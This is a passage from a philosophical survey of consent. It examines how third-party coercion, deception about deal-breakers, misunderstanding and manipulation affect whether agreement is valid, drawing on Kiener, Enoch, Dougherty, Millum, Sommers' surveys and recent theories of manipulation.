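Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the tattooist does not wrong her. She has no grounds to resent him or demand an apology, though she has every reason to resent the man who threatened her. The tattooist may tattoo her because she asked him to, which is how valid consent normally works. The tattoo is not permissible merely because it does less harm than a beating, since that would allow him to go ahead even if she refused. Kiener therefore sees no reason to distinguish a "reasonable joint decision" from valid consent.

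Kiener also doubts that the decision has to be reasonable for both of them. Suppose someone will kill the tattooist if he does the tattoo, and the woman manipulates him into doing it anyway. The decision doesn't take proper account of his interests, but he does not wrong her by doing the tattoo.

On Kiener's view, coercion voids consent only if the recipient obtained the consent by coercion. If the coercion merely motivated the victim to consent, her consent is valid. A recipient can obtain consent by coercion in three ways:

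- He makes the threat himself or helps someone else to make it.
- He exploits the threat to get something extra. If the tattooist charges five times his usual price because the woman is desperate, her consent to the price is void, but her consent to the tattoo is not.
- He helps the threat to succeed by refusing her a way out that would cost him little. If the coercer admires the tattooist's work and would drop the threat after a phone call, the tattooist has to make the call.

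Ignorance does not always excuse the recipient. In another of Kiener's cases, a woman agrees to donate a kidney to her cousin because her uncle has threatened her. The surgeon should have noticed the threat, and could have spoken to her alone and issued a confidential statement that she was not a suitable donor. Her consent is void even though the surgeon knew nothing about the threat. In a later book chapter, Kiener requires recipients to be able to justify tolerating other people's influence on the person who consents.

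In the hardest case for this view, a man who never meets the victim receives an envelope containing the login details for her bank account and a note inviting him to use them. The envelope also contains a video of her writing the note at gunpoint. She has since escaped, and he has no way to contact her. It would clearly be wrong for him to log in, but he seems to have done nothing wrong before then that could have voided her consent. Kiener answers that logging in is itself the wrong that voids it, because he could have spared her the loss by leaving the account alone.

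This gives the right verdict, but to reach it Kiener accepts that the woman's consent is valid, or neither valid nor void, until someone uses it. A more natural view is that a note written at gunpoint was worthless from the start. Kiener also offers a version in which the consent starts out void but the recipient can make it valid by acting well, though this concedes a good deal to Millum.

*Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Gerver 2021) proposes a related test. Consent is valid if the recipient gives the victim every option he has a duty to offer, and no autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. The envelope case is a problem for this test too, because the recipient cannot offer the woman anything.

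### Partial validity

In *Consenting Under Coercion*, Sameer Bajaj and Patrick Tomlin compare two similar threats. In one case, a man will kill a woman unless she has sex with a second man. In the other, he will kill her unless she *consents* to sex with the second man, whether or not the sex takes place. In both cases, the second man overhears the threat and the woman agrees to have sex with him. Bajaj and Tomlin think the second man may act on her agreement if only the sex will save her life. If agreeing is enough to save her, they think he seriously wrongs her by having sex with her.

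The woman is under equal pressure in both cases, so it is hard to see how her consent could be fully valid in one and not in the other. The cases differ in whether the act would save her, but the good an act would do does not normally affect whether someone has validly consented to it. Gerver's test has a particular difficulty with the man who overhears the threat. If he promises not to touch her, he has given her every option he owes her, so her consent to sex seems valid, but only on condition that he never acts on it.

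Bajaj and Tomlin conclude that severe coercion leaves consent at most partially valid. Partially valid consent weakens the recipient's duty without removing it. Saving the woman's life is a strong enough reason to outweigh the weakened duty, but not the full duty he would have if she refused. If her agreement alone saves her, he has no reason strong enough to outweigh even the weakened duty. Dougherty had already argued that partially valid consent can make a wrong less serious. Bajaj and Tomlin add that it can make an act permissible when combined with another strong reason.

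On this view, the recipient wrongs the victim even when he does what he should. Bajaj and Tomlin compare him to someone who promises a friend not to worry her parents while she travels, but then tells them that she is in grave danger. He is right to tell them, but he still breaks his promise. They think it would be insulting to call the sex fully consensual, and that the recipient should regret how compromised the victim's consent was. This is convincing about sex under threat of death, but less so about the tattooist, who does not seem to owe the woman an apology.

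Bajaj and Tomlin test their view with a case in which a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She does not mind which she loses, and she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. It seems that he may, but saving the vase cannot be the compelling reason he needs, because she cares no more about it than about the teapot. Dougherty can easily explain why he may, because he holds that a sincere request authorises the bystander to act on her behalf. Bajaj and Tomlin object that consent does not usually require a request. For example, a man who says "If you must" to a visitor lets her in while making it clear that he would rather she stayed away. They treat the woman's request as an additional reason to smash the teapot, because it gives her some control over which wrong she suffers. If she merely shrugged and said he could smash it if he liked, he should leave it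 alone.

Partial validity is harder to apply to payments, because money is usually either transferred or not. Enoch agrees that consent can have degrees of force, but points out that this cannot solve the original puzzle, since the bodyguard is *fully* entitled to his fee. Bajaj and Tomlin could reply that Badguy never coerced Goodguy into hiring the bodyguard. That reply would explain the bodyguard's case, but not the case of the stranger whom Badguy chose to receive the money.

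### Consent to one thing rather than another

Enoch's own solution is that people always consent to one thing rather than to some alternative, usually without spelling the alternative out. A customer who pays for coffee agrees to have the coffee and lose the money rather than keep the money and stay thirsty. Preferences also depend on the alternative. Someone with toothache prefers visiting the dentist to suffering longer, but would much rather not have the toothache at all.

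When Badguy demands money for himself and threatens to beat Goodguy if he refuses, Goodguy consents to paying rather than being beaten, which explains how he can later be proud of having made a sensible choice. But he never consents to paying rather than keeping his money and being left in peace. Badguy owes him that last option, so Goodguy's consent to pay rather than be beaten doesn't entitle Badguy to keep the money.

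Badguy owes Goodguy the option of being left in peace, but the bodyguard does not. The bodyguard isn't responsible for Badguy's behaviour and can treat the threat as part of the circumstances, as he could a natural disaster. His contract with Goodguy is valid because Goodguy agreed to pay rather than go unprotected. If Goodguy then sues Badguy for the cost of the bodyguard, Badguy cannot reply that Goodguy consented to the expense. But if the bodyguard is working with Badguy, he too owes Goodguy the option of being left in peace, and the contract is void.

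If the stranger doesn't know about the threat, Enoch treats him like the bodyguard. If he does know, he could hold the money until the danger has passed and then return it, and he owes it to Goodguy to do so if this is no great burden. Goodguy never agreed to let him keep the money rather than hold it temporarily, so it doesn't become his.

The account has difficulty with the case where the innocent stranger later learns of the threat and Goodguy asks for his money back. Enoch agrees that the stranger should return it but says the original consent was valid. He compares the stranger to someone who finds a stash of money, may take it, and must give it back once the owner turns up. The comparison seems to favour Millum, because a finder has to return money that was never his, whereas someone who receives a valid gift can normally keep it even if the giver changes his mind. Enoch could say instead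 that the relevant alternative changes when the stranger learns the truth. But whether the stranger owns the money would then depend on what he finds out afterwards, which is much like Kiener's difficulty with the envelope.

The accounts give the following verdicts on four of these cases. Some are stated by the authors, and others follow from their principles.

| Case | Millum | Kiener | Bajaj and Tomlin | Enoch |
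|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodguy hires a bodyguard | Valid, if Badguy does not control the decision to hire | Valid | Valid, if Badguy has not coerced him into hiring | Valid |
| Goodguy pays a stranger who is unaware of the threat | Void | Valid, unless the stranger should have known | Partly valid | Valid, but the stranger should return the money if asked |
| Only a tattoo will save the victim, and she asks for it | Void, but the tattooist may go ahead | Valid | Partly valid; he may go ahead but wrongs her | Valid |
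| The recipient knows that pretending would be enough | Void | Void | At most partly valid; he may not go ahead | Void |

### Who is relying on the yes

Another of Enoch's cases shows why the victim's state of mind cannot settle whether consent is valid. Badguy sends Goodguy an anonymous text message ordering him to pay a man standing nearby, and Goodguy pays without knowing who the man is. If the man is Badguy, he has no right to the money, but Enoch thinks an innocent stranger would have a right to it, even though Goodguy's thoughts, fears and words would be the same in both cases.

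Millum would say that the money belongs to neither man. But even on his view, what a recipient may do with a coerced agreement depends on what he knows and what else he could do for the victim. Enoch has the best explanation for this, which is that the same agreement can authorise one person and not another because they owe the victim different alternatives. This also accounts for much of what Bajaj and Tomlin wanted to preserve. A woman who asks for a tattoo to escape a beating has never agreed to be tattooed rather than left alone, and she can hold that against the man who threatened her without accusing the tattooist of wrongdoing.

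Valid consent to one person does not excuse another person's coercion. Smith and Mackie use Kiener's account to argue that employees can voluntarily consent to a vaccine that their employer requires, because the clinician who gives the injection has not coerced them. *Vaccine mandates impair voluntariness, even if consent-receivers do not* replies that this may clear the clinician but does not justify the mandate. Even the clinician may be implicated if the state both imposes the mandate and employs her. *If consent under third-party coercion is voluntary, we should rethink informed consent* raises the broader worry that if consent can be voluntary in these conditions, obtaining it may no longer be enough to show respect for patients.

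The same question arises for Mr R's psychiatrist. Suppose his family had no right to make their care conditional on the treatment. On Millum's view, his consent would be void, and the psychiatrist would have to look for an alternative he preferred. On Kiener's view, his consent would be valid unless she had neglected some reasonable way of helping him. On Enoch's account, she does not owe him his family's care, but as his doctor she may well owe him an attempt to change their minds or find someone else to look after him. If she could do either but simply books the treatment, she cannot rely on his consent.

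## Lies, ignorance and mistaken agreement

People can be deceived into agreeing to something even when nobody is pressuring them. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines letting someone dye his hair chestnut brown, only to find that the dye is pink. He agreed gladly, but he never consented to pink hair. Ignorance does not always void consent, however. If it did, nobody could consent to anything, because nobody knows everything about what they are agreeing to.

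### How much a person has to understand

Researchers run drug trials to find out things that nobody yet knows about the drug, and someone who has sex for the first time cannot know what it will feel like. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, take it that people can validly consent to both. But some understanding is essential. If a woman asks to kiss a man and he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, his yes is not consent to a kiss. Millum and Bromwich conclude that a consent-giver has to understand only three things:

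1. that she is giving consent;
2. how to give or refuse it;
3. what she is being asked to consent to.

The third condition needs explaining, because any act has countless true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich choose the one from which both parties can tell how their rights against each other will change. A patient who lets a doctor "draw" his blood has to know that she will put a needle in his arm and remove some. If he thinks she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, she has no permission to use the needle. But he doesn't have to know how the needle will feel, or even what the risks are.

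Surprisingly, Millum and Bromwich argue that a person can give valid consent without understanding the risks. Suppose Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, agrees to join a vaccine trial at his oncologist's invitation. In one case, the injection has a risk that no scientist has suspected, and his consent is valid. In another, the oncologist knows about the risk and keeps it from him, and his consent is invalid. Miguel understands exactly as much in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich argue that the oncologist made his consent invalid by withholding a fact she had reason to think would matter to him, and so taking control of his decision. If she explains the risks properly and he fails to take them in, his consent can still be valid. On this view, the many trial volunteers who misunderstand what careful researchers have told them could still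 have given valid consent.

On this account, some misunderstandings still void consent. Vincent agrees to a muscle biopsy, imagining the thin needle that nurses use for blood tests. The doctor means to use a much larger one. The consent form describes it accurately, but Vincent has not taken this in, and he would have refused if he had. If he took "needle" to cover any medical needle, he consented. If he had only the thin kind in mind and the doctor meant the large one, they failed to communicate and his consent is void, although she did nothing wrong. It is odd that the validity of his consent depends on which of these he meant, since he may not know himself. Still, an honest mistake about what the other person is going to do can evidently void consent.

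### The deal-breaker principle

Many people think that someone who lies about his job or his age to get sex is sleazy but has not done anything gravely wrong. *Not What I Agreed To* describes a common view on which lies about a partner's identity or a condom void consent, while lies about interests and tastes do not. Dougherty rejects this distinction. His argument has two premises:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her valid consent.
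2. Someone who deceives another person into sex does not have her valid consent.

It follows that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong. The argument covers only lies that hide a deal-breaker, a fact that makes the other person unwilling, all things considered. If a man starts a conversation by pretending to like a stranger's umbrella, he has not deceived her into sex if she would be just as willing to have sex knowing he was pretending.

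Dougherty supports the first premise by appealing to people's rights over their own bodies, which are especially stringent for sex because control over it matters so much to them. He then argues that the lack of consent explains the seriousness of sexual wrongs better than harm does. A man who has sex with a comatose patient may leave her uninjured and unaware of it, but he has still done something terrible. We would not change our minds on learning that such acts are rarely discovered.

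To support the second premise, Dougherty imagines Victoria, a hippie who wants to sleep only with people who share her love of nature and peace. Chloe is a soldier who likes animals only for eating or hunting. She tells Victoria that she did humanitarian work in a war zone and loves petting animals, and they sleep together.

Anyone who thinks Victoria validly consented has to explain how she differs from a woman whose partner is impersonating her lover. The usual explanation is that some facts about a sexual encounter are central and others peripheral. Similarly, under the common law, fraud about the nature of the act voids consent, but fraud about what induces someone to agree does not. Dougherty objects that listing the central facts means ranking other people's reasons for having sex. Only Victoria can say how much a partner's politics should matter to her. If she decides which facts are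 central, the obvious criterion is whether a fact would change her decision, and that makes every deal-breaker central.

He next gives an example that doesn't involve sex. Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into the flat of a friend who loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane and he hands over his key. The friend agreed to let in a dog, but not the one she has, so Aisha has in effect trespassed. This is most obvious if he has told her "no Chihuahuas", but it is also true if she merely knows how he feels, or lies in case he might object.

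Finally, Dougherty argues that such lies void consent because people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and their intentions have limits they never spell out. Someone who plans to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies. Likewise, Victoria did not intend to permit sex with a soldier.

The Chihuahua case is persuasive even without this theory, which has much wider consequences. Suppose Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Nobody has lied, but Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is void. He adds that Candace is blameless, because she had no reason to suspect the problem.

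### Control rather than ignorance

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree that a lie about a deal-breaker voids consent, but they reject Dougherty's theory of why it does. If an undiscovered deal-breaker is enough to void consent, two people about to have sex after a first date should expect that there is one. Perhaps she would not sleep with him if she knew how he had voted, or that he had not washed his hands. A doctor who suspects that a head injury has left a patient confused must check before treating him, even if this takes hours. By the same reasoning, the couple should spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers, or not have sex. Dougherty can split this task between them, since he suggests that a man who sleeps only with people born under Pisces may have to say so himself, but this does not help with objections that neither person can foresee.

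Bromwich and Millum also argue that the theory fails to distinguish regret from violation. Suppose a woman knowingly sleeps with a married man and feels so guilty afterwards that she would have refused had she known how she would feel. Her consent was surely valid. This objection is weaker, because Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, treats "she would have refused" as only a rule of thumb for identifying deal-breakers. The validity of her consent depends on the content of her attitudes when she agreed, and she was willing to sleep with a man she knew to be married.

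In their own explanation, Bromwich and Millum compare lies to threats. Yadira wants $50 from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online or, knowing that he worries about refugees, pretend to be collecting for refugee children. Either way, she controls his decision by means she has no right to use. On this account, a lie voids consent if it conceals a fact that would have changed the decision and the liar has reason to think so. The problem is the recipient's disclosure, not the consent-giver's lack of understanding. Courtney's consent is therefore valid, because Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did and could not have used their history to control her.

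Neil Manson objects to treating all deal-breakers alike. As Bromwich and Millum describe his view, deal-breakers can be weak or strong, just as threats can. A lie about a lover's income may only tip the balance, so that the woman would have agreed even knowing the truth if her circumstances had been slightly different. Other lies hide something she would refuse in almost any circumstances, and Manson thinks that only these misdirect her decision enough to void her consent. Bromwich and Millum reply that a woman who has slept with a married man because he lied will not feel better on hearing that she might easily not have minded, since she did mind and the lie gave him all the control he needed to get her agreement.

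They are right about whether she consented, but the strength of her objection may still affect how badly he wronged her. In his chapter, Dougherty mentions Boonin's suggestion that sex without valid consent is sometimes only a minor wrong. That would make the deal-breaker principle much easier to accept, but Dougherty would have to give up the first premise of his original argument.

### Starting from duties or from awareness

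Dougherty's chapter distinguishes two ways of explaining how lies affect consent. *Duty-first* accounts start with the duties of the person receiving consent, such as duties not to deceive, and hold that consent is void if he breaches a sufficiently important one. *Awareness-first* accounts start with what the person giving consent must be aware of, from which we can work out what others must tell her. Bromwich and Millum's account of lies is duty-first, while Dougherty's theory about intentions is awareness-first.

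The skis case seems to support duty-first accounts, since Candace has breached no duty. Dougherty argues instead that Courtney's consent is void. He imagines a version in which Candace knows the skis' history and hides it, which would clearly void Courtney's consent. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions, so he infers that her consent is void in both. But his own nightclub cases count against this inference. The club owner fears the same loss whether a customer threatens slander or merely threatens to stay away, yet only the threat of slander voids his consent. If consent can depend on whether a threat was legitimate, it can also depend on how a false belief arose.

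Mistakes about the act itself are different because they may invalidate consent even when the other person has done nothing wrong. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer describe a man who asks to borrow a woman's lawn blower. She thinks he said "lawn mower" and says yes. He does nothing wrong by taking the blower. But if he had asked to keep it, Millum and Bromwich think she could demand it back, because her consent was invalid. A duty-first account cannot explain this, since he did not deceive her or fail to disclose anything.

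Duty-first accounts also have trouble with deception that makes no difference. Suppose Miguel's oncologist deliberately hides a trial's risk from him, but he already knows about it from another source and joins the trial. She has failed in her duty, but his consent seems valid. An awareness-first account easily explains why, because he knew about the risk. Millum and Bromwich have to add that only successful control voids consent, and that the oncologist's attempt failed. The addition is reasonable, since it is hard to see how deception could void an agreement it did nothing to bring about, but not every duty-first account includes it. Dougherty describes a proposal by Lazenby and Gabriel that deception voids consent to sex if and only if it breaches a duty of disclosure. Read literally, this would void a woman's consent if her partner lied about an infection she would not have minded.

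Defenders of duty-first accounts must also say which duties matter. Two people haggling over a car lease can reach a valid agreement even if one plays down her interest and the other misleads her about the lowest price he would accept. Joan McGregor suggests looking at what people expect, since victims find impersonation far more shocking than an exaggerated income. Dougherty replies that even if impersonating people's spouses became so common that victims expected it, they would not thereby consent. Expectations are more plausibly relevant to haggling, where both sides know the conventions and can allow for some bluffing.

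Dougherty notes that the two approaches can be combined. In the best combination, consent is invalid if the consent-giver doesn't understand what the recipient is going to do, whatever the reason. Other facts matter only if the recipient got her agreement by deceiving her about a deal-breaker. Vincent's consent may then be void although nobody deceived him, while Courtney's is valid unless Candace knew about the skis. This reintroduces a distinction between the act and the facts surrounding it, which is as hard to draw as the one Dougherty criticised. But the distinction now matters only for innocent mistakes, so a liar cannot use it as an excuse.

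### False belief and self-direction

Faden and Beauchamp, like many others, hold that a person acts less autonomously if she acts on a relevant false belief. This view is a common reason for insisting that doctors inform their patients. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that the view is mistaken. His example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from cartoons and believed they were a few inches long. When Seamus first saw ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monsters. Taylor takes autonomy to be self-direction, so whether Seamus acted autonomously depends on Seamus himself. Since the size of raccoons is what made his belief false, Taylor concludes that its falsity cannot have made him less autonomous.

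Taylor holds that deception reduces autonomy. If a doctor conceals a drug's sexual side effects to make sure her patient takes it, she has made the decision for him. But if she mistakenly believes the drug has no such effects, he makes the decision himself, even though he is just as misinformed.

Taylor still thinks that patients need information. In his example, a woman whose religion forbids breaking the skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking that it involves only a tube down her throat. Taylor holds that she acts autonomously but does not consent to the incision. Dougherty would say that she does consent, because by the time he used a similar case in *The Scope of Consent*, he had given up the view that intentions alone determine what a person permits. Taylor's verdict is more convincing, because the woman is mistaken about what the surgeon will do to her body. Taylor infers that consent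 requires more knowledge than autonomy does, so protecting autonomy cannot justify the requirement to inform patients.

The best answer to Taylor builds on a remark of Sarah Buss's that he quotes. If someone does one thing because she mistakenly thinks it will avoid another, then in an obvious sense she has not authorised what she is doing. Whether she has authorised an act depends on how her intention relates to the act, so facts about the act must matter. Taylor already allows facts outside a person's mind to affect her autonomy if they concern her mental states, as a deceiving doctor's intentions do. The falsity of her belief concerns her mental states too. Taylor can reply that Seamus directed his attempt to report monsters, even though the attempt failed. But people value autonomy partly because they want a say in what happens to them, not just in what they try to do, and the woman who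 wakes up with an incision has had less of a say than she thought.

Taylor also argues that the usual view would make autonomy too rare. On that view, someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that he could have dated Jack, whom he prefers, does not choose autonomously. A defender can answer that ignorance of better alternatives does not undermine autonomy, just as Taylor himself says it does not undermine consent.

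### What ordinary people think

Many people do not share the philosophers' view that lies void consent. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American adults short stories in which one person lies about something he knows to be a deal-breaker, and asked them to rate how far the other person had consented, from 0 to 100. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men and Frank falsely tells her that he is single. The 100 participants rated Ellen's consent at 77 on average. The most common rating was 100, chosen by 32 per cent, and only 12 per cent gave a rating below 50. They still rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100.

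The results were similar in non-sexual cases. The average was 67 for a surgeon who lied about insurance cover, 73 for a researcher who lied about the purpose of a study, 73 for a house seller who lied about termites and 82 for police who lied about what they were searching for. The pattern also held in a nationally representative sample. The lowest average in the series, 49, was for a man who lied about having HIV and infected his partner. Even in that case, 60 per cent of participants said he had not raped her.

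When participants said that a deceived person had consented, they may have meant only that the person said yes. To test this, Sommers described a patient who wants bunion surgery only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon admits that it does not, she refuses, and he operates anyway while she is under anaesthetic for another procedure. In the other, he lies that it does and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 when she refused and 42 when he lied. Participants rated the punishment he deserved at 6.2 on a seven-point scale when she refused and 5.0 when he lied.

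Sommers takes this as evidence that people treat deceived agreement as morally transformative. But 42 is below the midpoint, and 60 per cent of participants would have found the lying surgeon liable for battery, not significantly fewer than the 69 per cent who would have when the patient refused. These results fit the idea that a lie leaves consent partly valid better than the idea that it leaves consent intact. In further studies, Sommers found that participants treated threats and incapacity as more damaging to consent than lies, and distinguished between lies much as the common law does.

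*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* reports that laypeople, unlike people with legal training, think a buyer has consented to written terms that contradict what the seller told her. Cheated consumers often do not complain because they believe the contract binds them. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025) surveyed what people find misleading in three familiar consumer transactions and called for more research on how they understand deception. In *Forms of Commitment*, Sommers and Bohns (2026) found that people regard written consent as more binding than spoken consent. They did not study lies, but their finding may help explain why laypeople treat a signed contract as binding even when the seller has lied.

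Surveys cannot establish that a deceived person's consent is valid, because most people could be wrong about what a lie entitles the liar to do. They can show that philosophers need to argue that deception invalidates consent instead of treating it as common sense, and they help predict how jurors will judge a case. In commerce, they may also bear on whether consent is valid, since what a seller communicates depends partly on how buyers usually understand him. Sales talk that everyone discounts deceives nobody, but this does not help the seller in the termites story, because his buyers believed him.

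## Manipulation short of threats and lies

People can also get someone to agree without threatening them or saying anything false. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do something she would rather not do, and he has run out of good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics he might try. He could charm her until she wants to please him, make her feel guilty, nag her, heighten one of her fears, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, though some cases depend on the details. For example, it may be fair to make Tonya feel guilty if what she wants to do is seriously wrong.

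Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent, but they disagree about which influences are manipulative. Some of what is called manipulation must leave consent valid, because it is so common that very few agreements would otherwise survive. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives examples from an ordinary morning. The toothpaste contains a whitener whose only purpose is to suggest cleanliness. A parent gets a small daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that dressing fast will prove she is grown up, then puts on a big smile for the grumpy landlord on the stairs.

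### What makes an influence manipulative

The most popular formula, which Cohen traces to Lawrence Stern, is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities instead of appealing to them. This covers flattery, a high opening price that makes the next one look modest, and a small gift that prepares the way for a large request. But it also covers a customer who smiles at a clerk and an applicant who dresses smartly for an interview, and nobody normally accuses them of manipulation.

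Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits someone who slowly erodes another person's trust in her own memory, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows both what the teenager is doing and why, so changing the definition to say that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their methods would not solve the problem.

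In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of what the manipulator thinks it should be. Iago does this to Othello, and people who guilt-trip others do it by making them feel guiltier than the situation deserves. Klenk offers a counterexample in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. He is manipulating her without trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

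Mark's tactic looks more like pressure. In 1986 Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced that he needs it, and he could say no, but it would be awkward. Defining manipulation as pressure weaker than coercion fits this case well but doesn't cover Iago, who can mislead Othello without pressing him. Several philosophers, beginning with Joel Rudinow in 1978, have therefore accepted both kinds of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that joining two accounts with an "or" leaves it unclear why we use one word for both.

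In 2025, Noggle tried to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. He now thinks that manipulators induce mistakes. A tricked person adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while a pressured person makes the mistake of acting against her own better judgement. This account fits someone who knows she shouldn't have another drink but gives in to her friends. It fits the nagged parent less well if he has calmly concluded that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

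Klenk instead holds that manipulators choose their methods without regard to whether those methods reveal reasons to the other person. This explains how a school cafeteria manager can manipulate pupils by putting the healthy food where they are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad and doesn't mind how that comes about, though he has no wish to make them reason badly. But the applicant in the smart suit may be just as indifferent to whether her clothes reveal a reason to hire her, so Klenk has to either call her a manipulator too or explain why her indifference is harmless.

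Renzo, whose idea of defective consent came up earlier, argued in 2025 that manipulators turn a person's agency against itself rather than bypass it. They deliberately interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The account explains manipulation for someone's own good well. If Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into sticking to the decision, he helps her reach her goal but also treats her as if she were not free to choose whether to pursue it. The cafeteria manager's case is harder for Renzo to explain, because the manager doesn't intend the pupils to choose badly or for bad reasons. According to the encyclopedia, "reasons" also needs explaining, since what Tonya has most reason to do may differ from what she has reason to do given her beliefs.

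After reviewing attempts like these, Cohen concludes that manipulation has no strict definition. He thinks we call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a machine. Several features make that description more apt, such as exploiting a weakness, being hidden, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people expect in the situation, but none is essential. This would explain why each definition has exceptions and why there are so many borderline cases. The problem is that Cohen also counts it as manipulation when someone soothes a nervous guest's insecurities by non-rational means, although most people use the word as a criticism.

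A definition may matter less to the study of consent than it seems. Some of these tactics are in fact threats or lies. Mark, for example, attaches a penalty to refusing his lunch, and it makes little difference that he would suffer it himself. Someone who exaggerates the benefits of a plan is often deceiving people about it. The cases are difficult when a flatterer, or someone who plays on guilt or fear, makes no false statement and imposes no penalty.

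### Wronged, but still choosing

In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her argument as follows. First, manipulation normally relies on the victim making a choice rather than taking that choice away. Second, an autonomous person would have no reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often, and perhaps necessarily, encourage by behaving in ways we could fairly call manipulative.

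Defenders of the link with autonomy have replied to both parts. Autonomy may include being able to achieve one's chosen ends, which is harder when one is misinformed or under pressure. And if an autonomous person would welcome the manipulation in courtship, that may show only that this kind of manipulation is not wrong. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) argues, against Buss, that manipulation, like lies and paternalistic coercion, deprives people of agency and insults their dignity.

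Even if Buss is right about choice, manipulated consent may still be invalid. A mugger also relies on his victim to make a choice, and Dougherty's hippie chose to sleep with the soldier who had lied to her. Buss's second point, that people accept different kinds of influence from different people, is more useful here. Someone who enjoys being wooed by a lover has not agreed to let a surgeon woo her into an operation. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship.

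Sophie Gibert (2023) goes further than Buss. She argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024) describes her examples in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent, who has been playing safe, for his caution, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks. A police negotiator persuades a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Each makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them wrongs anyone, and she points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.

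Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. The hostage taker has forfeited his claim not to be treated in these ways. The other examples are more controversial than Gibert allows, since referees can penalise rugby players for faking injuries and some writers on negotiation think the parties should not bluff at all. Where such tactics are acceptable, Parmer thinks the conventions of the activity make them so. Boxers may knock each other out, but that doesn't cast doubt on the general rule against knocking people out.

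Gibert replies that a negotiator may flatter her counterpart but may not dredge up a painful secret to make him too ashamed to bargain well. If he had given up his right against having his reasoning made worse, both tactics should be acceptable. Parmer responds that the second tactic wrongs him by invading his privacy, just as someone who lets a visitor into her house can still complain if he breaks down the door. This seems right, but it also shows that other rights explain much of what makes such tactics wrong, which was Gibert's point.

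Gibert's view is harder to defend in another case. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance with her. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that it will be hard to find one that forbids misleading people but allows manipulating them.

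Whether Gibert or Parmer is right, the customer who bought a sweater after seeing the suits validly consented to pay for it. On Gibert's view nobody wronged him, and on Parmer's the conventions of selling may have permitted the tactic. The man whose secret came out has a better case for escaping his deal, because the negotiator infringed one of his rights and got the terms she wanted by doing so. The husband in Dougherty's nightclub case humiliated his wife, but that isn't why she agreed. These cases might suggest that manipulation voids consent whenever it wrongs someone and the wrong causes them to consent.

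### Recruiting volunteers for research

*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) rejects that conclusion. It begins with Dr Khan, who is struggling to find patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague tells him to ask patients himself instead of having the staff do it, because these patients don't like to say no to doctors. The colleague also tells him to make them wait to see him, and to sit behind his desk in his white coat and stethoscope when he asks.

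Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" for every way of influencing people, short of coercion, that disrespects their autonomy. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Deceptive manipulation* misleads someone about a fact that bears on the decision, as a lie about a deal-breaker does.
- *Motivational manipulation* gets someone to act on a desire that she would, on reflection, reject as a reason. A Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting his society, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays.
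- *Circumstantial manipulation* uses illegitimate means to put someone in a situation where agreeing is the most reasonable thing to do. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and "forgets" his wallet, knowing that John would never leave a bill unpaid.

All three wrong the victim, but Mandava and Millum think only deception voids consent. The passer-by knows what she is giving and to whom, and is free to walk away. She couldn't demand her money back after thinking it over. John fully understands the situation once the bill arrives and could pay his half and leave, so Peter has behaved badly but hasn't robbed John.

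Mandava and Millum use the test for threats to decide when manipulation controls someone's choice. The test is roughly whether the person had a reasonable alternative. The passer-by and John both had one, so their decisions were still their own.

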